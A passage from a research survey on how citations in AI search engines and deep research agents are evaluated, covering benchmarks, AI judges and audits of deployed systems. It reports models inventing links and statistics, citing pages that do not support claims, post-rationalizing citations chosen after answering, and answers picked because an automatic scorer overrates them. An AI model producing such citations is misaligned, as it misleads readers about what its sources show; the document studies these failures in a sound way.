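Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which makes support almost certain but can leave the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced statements about biological evolution, each supported by its citation, while YouChat discussed society but cited nothing. The example shows that a poor answer can still get good citation scores. Liu and colleagues do not think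 the trade-off is inevitable, and results from four systems in early 2023 could hardly show that it is.

### Automating the score

Human grading took about four minutes per answer and cost up to a dollar. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced the human graders with a natural language inference model, a program trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions from three datasets and splits the source documents into 100-word passages.

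For recall, the program joins all the passages that a sentence cites and tests whether the sentence follows from them. For precision, it tests each citation separately. A citation fails if it does not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations together do. All the citations in a sentence fail if together they do not fully support it. The inference model cannot detect partial support, which tends to make ALCE's precision scores lower than human scores.

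Gao and colleagues anticipated that a system could get almost perfect citation recall and precision by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness. Copying the whole result produces an unnaturally long answer with a low fluency score, and copying only its first two sentences leaves out too much of the correct answer.

Scoring correctness separately also showed that it can diverge from citation quality. On questions from the Reddit forum, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected points when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it wrote from retrieved passages. Software then attached the closest passage it could find to each sentence of the answers from memory. Citation recall was 15.5% for those answers and 51.1% for the answers written from passages. The answers from memory were more correct but harder to check, because many of their true sentences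 resembled nothing in the retrieved text.

The automatic verdicts matched human ones for 85.1% of sentences on recall and 77.6% of citations on precision. They matched less well when the score was also used to choose the answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one dataset, this raised recall by 8.6 points when the program measured it and by 4.6 points when people did. Some answers were evidently chosen because the program scored them too high, a problem that grows when developers use citation scores as training rewards.

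### What newer benchmarks measure

A citation can support a claim and still be a poor choice. CiteEval, by Xu and colleagues, describes an answer about Newton's first law that cites a science-fiction film script, although the system had retrieved better sources. For its benchmark, annotators see everything the system retrieved, not just what it cited. They mark citations to delete or add, then rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5. On 1,000 answers, ALCE's automatic recall correlated with these ratings at only 0.22, compared with 0.67 for CiteEval's own automatic score.

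That comparison favours CiteEval because its score follows the same guidelines as the annotators. CiteEval also uses GPT-4o, a much stronger model than ALCE's. When Xu and colleagues tested another support-based recall score that used GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.53, so the stronger model probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

CiteEval also gives two results for each system, one for all statements that need a citation and one for only those that have one. The two results can rank systems differently. Llama-3-70b beat GPT-4o on all statements (0.909 to 0.898) but lost on cited statements (0.926 to 0.949). LongCite-8B, which was trained to write answers with citations, scored 0.846 on cited statements and 0.559 on all statements, because its answers were long and left 45% of statements uncited. Across models, longer answers tended to miss more citations, with a correlation of 0.68.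 Scores based only on cited statements are therefore too favorable to systems that write long answers and cite selectively.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each cited page on eight measures that a support score does not take into account, including factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and the authority of the page's publisher.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates deep research agents by extracting the citations from their finished reports and separately scoring whether each link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. A report calls the Taylor series a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum.

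TREC has also moved towards research tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a round with queries several sentences long and more than 150 submissions. The organisers assessed each response for completeness as well as attribution, which guards against systems deleting sentences to raise their attribution scores.

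Other researchers ask the model to quote the text that supports its claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes and grades each quote as giving full, partial or no support. The judge then compares the claim with a short passage instead of a whole document.

### How far AI judges can be trusted

Almost all these benchmarks use AI judges, so their scores depend on how well a model can recognise when a source supports a claim. An early study, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), reported about 85% accuracy for GPT-4, but warned that the result might have been biased because the answers came from Microsoft's New Bing, which was itself built on GPT-4.

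*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets with human labels, balanced so that guessing would score about 50%. It tested models as judges of whether a source supports a claim, and graded each judge by averaging its F1 scores for "supported" and "not supported". A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored about 80%. GPT-4, without that training, did no better than some much smaller models. Telling the judge to be stricter mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, since it rejected more bad citations but also more good ones.

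In 66% of 321 examined errors by GPT-3.5 as a judge, the model had missed or misread a detail. For example, it accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor to his party, when the source said only that he had fallen out of favour with the regime. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen a whole web page and the judge only an extract. Some of those errors may have been correct verdicts on the text it was given.

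An example from Li and colleagues shows how hard it can be to label whether a source supports a claim. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The extract says that by 2026 Ireland will not have taken part since a campaign 24 years earlier. Li and colleagues list the original label as faulty because, they say, the extract cannot support the claim. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the original annotator seems to have been right.

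*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used AI judges to find suspect labels in examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. At least 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. A perfect judge that matched the label on half of the ambiguous examples would score only about 89% on such data. The 80% ceiling in 2024 therefore reflected the limits of both the labels and the judges.

#### When people and judges disagree

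The largest comparison of human and model grading is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 11,000 human verdicts on the output of 45 systems. When people graded support on a three-level scale without seeing GPT-4o's grade, they agreed with it in 56% of cases. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of those cases, compared with 35% for people. On other topics, where people saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, agreement was 72%, but this is weaker evidence of reliability because the displayed grade may have influenced them.

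Some of the disagreement between the AI judge, GPT-4o, and the human judges came from human mistakes. Another person independently graded 537 of the disputed cases. In cases where the original human judge had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. Human judges had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. They had also accepted claims that the passage did not contain, perhaps because they knew the claims were true.

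The two sets of verdicts still produced similar rankings of the systems, with a rank correlation above 0.79. Errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out over thousands of citations. An AI judge can therefore be useful for comparing two systems even when it is too unreliable for identifying which citations to distrust.

#### What has improved since

Recent results for AI judges are better on some tasks. *Verifiable by Construction* had two people regrade 70 pairs of claims and quotes. One agreed with the AI judge on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%, about as often as they agreed with each other (91%). They endorsed all 30 of its verdicts of full support, and wherever they disagreed with it, the judge had been stricter. The sample was small, and short quotes are easier to judge than long pages.

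*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several AI judges with one annotator on 102 claims and found 80% to 90% agreement. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

The figures are lower on harder material. Leung and colleagues built a report on 25 subjects and planted errors or misleading citations in about 60% of its claims. Eight AI judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at a range of prices, then graded 624 pairs of claims and citations. Their agreement with the reference labels on factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six AI judges, two of them also among the eight tested, had proposed those labels, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disputes.

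Among the models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for factual support, but its lead was within the margin of error, and it cost roughly 23 times as much per verdict as GPT-5-mini. Judges with similar overall scores differed substantially in whether they tended to accept bad citations or reject good ones, which matters more than the overall score to someone screening medical answers.

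These studies used different data from AttributionBench, so they don't show exactly how much judges have improved on its 80%. But they suggest that a cheap general-purpose model now works reasonably well without special training, especially on short quotes.

#### One set of answers, several scores

The judge's strictness can change a published result severalfold. Goo and colleagues gave the same cited answers to five automatic judges. The most lenient judge graded about 3% of citations unsupported, while the strictest graded 14% to 18% unsupported. In a comparison on 300 cited sentences, three of the judges mostly agreed about which citations were good, but when one graded a citation unsupported, another graded it supported 60% to 80% of the time.

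A short calculation shows how this happens. Let p be the true precision, r the share of good citations that the judge accepts, and s the share of bad citations that it rejects. Then:

measured precision = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

On a set of scientific claims with human labels, GPT-4o correctly labeled 46% of the supported claims and 92% of the unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for the task, correctly labeled 90% and 54%. If the true precision were 90%, meaning that 90% of citations supported their claims, GPT-4o's labels would give a precision of 42% and AttrScore-3B's would give 86%.

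Anyone who knows r and s can run the calculation backwards to estimate the true precision, but values measured on one dataset do not apply to another. The strictest judge accepted only 25% of the good citations in the labelled set. At that rate it would have flagged at least three quarters of the citations in the real answers, but it flagged less than a fifth. The labelled claims were evidently much harder for it, so a company would have to measure r and s on a sample of its own system's answers.

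Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect judge without assuming its verdicts are correct. The judge scores each citation on how likely it is to support its claim. People label a sample of citations, and the method sorts the scores of the n unsupported ones from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, it sets the threshold at the k-th score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and flags every citation that scores at or below it. With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

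The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples resemble the errors the system makes. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold with easy examples, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but the wrong part of it. That threshold was meant to catch 90% of bad citations, but it caught 37% in a harder set of scientific claims, where the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. Resetting it with examples like these restored the guarantee but left people with more flagged citations to review.

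## Auditing deployed search and research systems

Citations in deployed search engines and research agents fail in four main ways, some much easier to notice than others. A dead link is obvious to anyone who clicks it, and a page on the wrong subject takes a few seconds to spot. Someone has to read a page on the right subject to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Even a careful reader who doesn't know the publisher can miss the fourth failure, a page that fully supports a false claim.

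None of the audits below scored the citations of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and nearly all the models they tested now have successors.

### Dead and invented links

A program can check whether a link loads, but a failed link doesn't show whether the page ever existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted links with an archived copy as stale and the rest as hallucinated, meaning that the model had probably invented them.

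One audit covered ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now superseded. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed and 3.0% to 13.3% looked invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's Deep Research had a fairly high failure rate, 10.1%, but only 3.5% of its links looked invented, because most of the failed links pointed to real pages that had gone offline.

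Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. The difference comes entirely from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average search model. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which pushes the rates up.

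This failure is unusually easy to repair. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that performs both checks, and let models use it to test and replace their links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure is probably too low, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links looked invented. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

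The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links still failed. Because the program checks only whether a page loads, a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any live one.

Scholarly references need a different test because they often have no link. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 by giving it details of 1,000 papers and asking for 20 relevant references for each. The model had no search tools and answered from memory, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model works through a task before it answers. Software looked for each reference in four bibliographic databases and counted it as verified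 if the title and authors closely matched a record.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No acceptable match | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Bibliographic details correct | 61.5% | 71.7% |

Verification improved in every field, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points. Some of the gain may reflect a shift towards famous papers, which the databases index better. GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily invent the papers that had no match, and matching doesn't test whether a paper supports any claim.

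OpenAI's summaries of the model's reasoning mentioned caution and checking more often at high effort. But at either effort level, reference lists whose summaries stressed checking were not consistently more reliable, so such remarks are not reliable evidence that the references exist.

### Pages on the wrong subject

*Cited but Not Verified*, the May 2026 audit of deep research agents, checks whether cited links work, whether the linked pages are relevant, and whether they support the claims citing them. Its researchers ran 14 models in a research agent that searched the web and wrote cited reports. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench, described below, and BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search problems. The paper reports using 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model may have answered only 30.

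An AI judge tested relevance by reading the first 5,000 characters of the cited page and deciding whether it was on the same topic as the claim. It tested support by checking the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the page.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
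| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
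| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The true relevance rates may be higher, because the relevant part of a long page can come after the first 5,000 characters. Someone who clicks a few links and skims the pages will therefore find little wrong.

Some products also list pages that none of their sentences cite, which can make an answer look better researched than it is. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that 52% of the pages listed by GPT-5 with web search and 66% of those listed by YouChat's deep research mode were uncited in August 2025.

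### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* found the weakest results when it checked whether cited pages supported the claims. They supported only 39% to 77% of claims from commercial models. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5.

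The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and other actions) an agent could make before writing its report. Raising the limit made support worse for both models tested.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every depth, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers think that a model with many sources confuses what each one contains. This is plausible, but the samples appear to be small. For Claude Opus 4.6 at 10 calls, the three scores are consistent with a sample of only 39 citations. The scoring may also contribute, because the rule for matching citations to sentences would lower the score on its own if deeper research led to longer passages between citations.

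#### Why another benchmark found much better support

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported far higher figures a year earlier in *DeepResearch Bench*. People with doctorates or long experience in the field wrote the benchmark's 100 research tasks, which cover 22 fields and are half in English and half in Chinese. The four deep research agents had citation accuracy, another name for citation precision, of 78% to 90%. Models with ordinary search tools ranged from 39% for Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models are now superseded.

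The two audits used different systems and rules, so the gap doesn't show that citations got worse in 2026. Du and colleagues tested finished products, while *Cited but Not Verified* ran models in its own agent, with instructions on how to cite and the minimum amount to search.

Measured citation support probably depends heavily on the rule for matching citations to sentences. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* applies the citation to all three sentences, so support is 33%. Du and colleagues used a language model to identify which statements a citation covered. If the model matched the citation to only the last sentence, support would be 100%. They also merged statements that repeated the same fact and cited the same page.

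*Cited but Not Verified* also counted a claim as unsupported whenever its judge was uncertain. Du and colleagues asked whether the page gave sufficient evidence, and they describe no separate rule for uncertain cases. *Cited but Not Verified* mentions the 5,000-character limit only for judging relevance, but if the limit also applied to judging support, many good citations to long pages would have failed.

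Three product names appear in both the DeepResearch Bench and DeepTRACE audits. Of the three, OpenAI's product ranks last in DeepResearch Bench and first in DeepTRACE.

| Deep research product | Citation accuracy, DeepResearch Bench | Citation accuracy, DeepTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90% | 58% |
| Gemini | 81% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 78% | 79% |

DeepTRACE reports 40% for Gemini in its text and 50% in its table, but Gemini comes last of the three either way. The products also changed between the audits, and OpenAI's agent was using GPT-5 by the time of DeepTRACE.

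More than half of DeepTRACE's 303 questions were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have favoured OpenAI's product, and its verdicts on support correlated with human ones at only 0.62. Still, GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored just 31%, the lowest in that comparison. Of these three products, Perplexity's did best in the first audit and OpenAI's in the second.

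Good research can also come with almost no citations. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the best scores for factuality, coverage and reasoning. But it scored under 5 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely tied a claim to a source, leaving readers to find the evidence again themselves.

### Finding where an agent loses its evidence

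An audit of the finished report can show that a citation failed, but not why. Many deep research systems divide the work among agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Errors can enter a claim or its citation whenever one agent passes material to another.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors in the three open-source systems ranked highest on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. They compared each badly cited sentence in a report with everything the orchestrator had received. If that material didn't fully support the sentence, they counted the error as a hallucination by the orchestrator. If it did, they checked whether the supporting material had citations and whether the orchestrator had kept the necessary ones. If the orchestrator had made no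 mistake, they repeated the test on the agent that supplied the material.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were missing or incomplete citations for claims that the agent's material supported. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Low citation recall can therefore reflect missing citations in one system and invented statistics in another.

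The figures for the orchestrator may overstate its share of the errors, because the search for the source of an error starts there and stops at the first mistake. If an earlier agent also made a mistake, the search counts only the orchestrator's. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's work separately, AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of sentences and its orchestrator in 31%. Agents that condensed one page at a time had much lower error rates, between 1% and 15% across the three systems.

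These results suggested two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations. Tested separately on 50 questions, each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, with no meaningful change in report quality. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The tracing is also imperfect, matching the final human label for 76% of 50 sentences.

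### Supporting pages that are unreliable

A support test can't detect an unreliable source, so auditors usually look up the publisher in a database of credibility ratings. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, did this for four assistants, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and other lists. They asked the assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. For each claim, they posed both as someone checking it and as someone who believed it.

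| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Even when a small share of citations point to disinformation sites, many conversations can include one. GPT-5 cited about 20 pages each time, and roughly one conversation in seven included a citation to a disinformation site. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, around three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

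GPT-5 cited credible sites more often in its slower "thinking" mode (86%) than outside it (70%). But it switched to that mode automatically, in only 58 of 600 conversations, and the questions in those conversations may have had better sources. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5 have since been replaced.

Ratings of whole sites are also a crude measure, because a good newspaper can publish a false story, and an answer may cite a propaganda site as an example of the falsehood it is correcting. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of the percentages for credible and non-credible sources, although readers may find obscure sites the hardest to judge.

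Even a set of reliable pages can mislead if the system selects them to suit the question. In DeepTRACE, between 55% and 95% of deep research answers to debate questions gave only one side. Every citation in such an answer could still support its claim and come from a credible publisher. According to the August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, no benchmark yet audits the full chain from claim to citation, passage and source reliability.

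### Medicine, law and news

SourceCheckup (Wu et al., 2025) audited medical answers by testing whether links worked, whether the linked pages supported each statement, and whether they supported the whole answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The second figure is higher because an answer can contain many statements and fails if any one of them lacks support.

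GPT-4o is now obsolete, but later models still gave medical links that didn't work. In a separate test by Rao and colleagues, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine failed, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The medical failure rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 7.1% and 5.3%. These figures measure only whether the links worked, so they don't show whether cited sources support the models' claims better than they did in SourceCheckup.

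In law, the best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Specialist legal tools search databases of real cases, which should make that mistake rarer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and still found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. An answer that cites a real case can therefore still fail, and a lawyer has to read the judgment to find out. These figures apply only to the 2024 versions of the tools.

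One of the largest audits of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU worked with the BBC and other members in 18 countries and 14 languages, and journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, with serious sourcing problems (31%) more common than major accuracy issues (20%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing.

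The EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but warned that the two studies' full results were not directly comparable. Tests from 2026 had mixed results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims.

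The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims then circulating online, both before and after it had published corrections. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's separate benchmark of 22 questions, no model repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and they attributed claims to sources inconsistently. These tests used different questions and criteria from the EBU's, so they can't show whether its 45% figure has fallen.

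### Newer models and missing information

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured how much of a subject a report covers, which citation audits largely don't measure.

Each of 144 research tasks had a hidden list of facts drawn from linked Wikipedia articles, and an AI judge checked which ones the system's report covered. Breadth measures coverage across the main branches of the subject, and depth measures how far the report follows chains of related facts. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of the two, so a very low score on either pulls it down. Claude Opus 5 came first with 57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%.

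The agents never saw the list, and a sensible report could leave out many facts that Wikipedia happens to link, so these scores don't mean that the reports missed about half of what mattered. The main scores also don't cover citations, so they can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 still has the problem with unsupported claims that *Cited but Not Verified* found in their predecessors.

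## Testing whether a model used the source it cites

A citation audit compares a finished answer with its sources. It can't show whether the model got the answer from them, because the model may have been able to answer without them. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks without giving them any search results. DeepSeek got 37% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 19%.

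*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" as an example. Suppose a system retrieves one document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another about Berlin's nightlife. A model that cites the first document may have taken the answer from it, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then found a matching passage, which is called post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way. A model that matches passages by the word "Berlin" may also cite the nightlife document, which doesn't support the claim.

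Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Here, citation faithfulness refers to the causal condition, which is the hardest to test. Some systems fail it by design because they finish the answer before running a separate search for pages to cite.

### Sources that agree and sources that cause

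Researchers had long used the word "attribution" for two relationships. Worledge, Shen and colleagues named them separately in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). A corroborative source agrees with the output, and a contributive source helped cause it.

In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer, whichever model gave it. Whether the fact sheet contributed to the answer depends on what the model would have said without it. If the model would have said "at least 3,000 kilometers", the fact sheet contributed to the figure. If it would have said "3,475,000 meters", the fact sheet made no difference to the content, because that is the same length.

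Worledge and colleagues were considering training documents, so their comparison requires a second model trained without the document. Retrieved passages are much easier to test, since a researcher only has to change the input and run the model again. *ContextCite* (2024) tests passages this way, scoring each one by how much the response would change without it, whereas citation recall and precision measure only corroboration.

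### Whether a reader needs more than support

Corroboration is enough for a reader who checks every claim, and people also remember facts first and look up references afterwards, but faithfulness matters for claims that nobody checks. A model that chooses citations by matching words will often pick passages that support its claims, but it will also pick some that share the words without supporting the claim. For example, if a lawyer asks about a rule that a new statute has changed, the model could give the old rule from memory and cite the new statute because it uses the same terms.

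A support test would catch that error if someone ran it on that claim. A company can measure support on a sample of answers without knowing how the model chose its citations, and the result should hold for similar questions and documents. The result may not hold for documents that contradict what the model learned in training, and companies often install a system that cites sources because their documents contain things the model doesn't know. If a model answers from memory, its citations also don't show how it reached its answers, so someone using them to investigate a mistake would be reading the wrong documents.

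### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, typically a name such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it. Then they ran the model again with the altered passage.

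The words "Emperor penguin" alone do not support any claim about penguins, so a model that cites the passage it drew on should have no reason to cite the altered one. Wallat and colleagues took a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% when the model had predicted that the passage would be relevant but had not cited it.

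These percentages cover only the reruns in which the original phrase appeared again, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If the model never cited the altered passage for the claim in the other reruns, the 57% would fall to 36% to 40% of all reruns. Command R+ can also attach several sources to one phrase, so some of the citations may have been added alongside the original source instead of replacing it.

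Later papers have left out these conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives "up to 57%" as the share of post-rationalized citations in current systems. The figure comes from a test of how one 2024 model responded to one kind of altered passage. The test doesn't show what share of the model's original citations, which pointed to unaltered passages, were post-rationalized.

### Adding a control

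Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages with nothing planted in them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added this control when they repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Qwen had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a Batman television episode's plot summary, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. On the second run, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still among the five passages.

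To find how often the planted words cause such a change, they subtract the control rate from the planted rate:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

They also kept every rerun, whether or not the copied words appeared again. The words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, so their reappearance doesn't show that planting them had any effect.

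The results for one dataset, Natural Questions, show how much the control can matter.

| Where the words went | What counts as citing the passage | Planted | Control | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | A citation for the same claim | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| A passage from another question | A citation for the same claim | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
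| A passage the answer had cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |
| A passage the answer had cited for another sentence | A citation for the same claim | 9 of 69 (13.0%) | 0 of 69 | +13.0 points |

In the third row, the control rate was 100% because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the answer already cited somewhere. The planted rate for this variant was 79% to 90% across the four datasets, so subtracting the control rate made every result negative. The high planted rates are therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. If anything, planting the words made these passages less likely to be cited.

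The effect returns in the last row, where only a citation for the same claim counts. The attributable rate there was 10.6 to 19.7 points across the datasets, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% also comes from passages that the model had cited for something else. They tried to count only citations for the same phrase, so their figure is not necessarily inflated in the same way, but they had no control to test whether it was.

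For the main variant (first row), Khan and Bhuyan could work out the control's result without running it. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and they had the model always choose its most likely next word, so it would give its original answer. That answer had not cited the passage for that claim.

### Search agents rewarded for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards each final answer that matches a reference. The training also rewarded some of R-Search's search steps, but it did not reward any of the three agents for citing the right passage. The table gives the attributable rate for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited.

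| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
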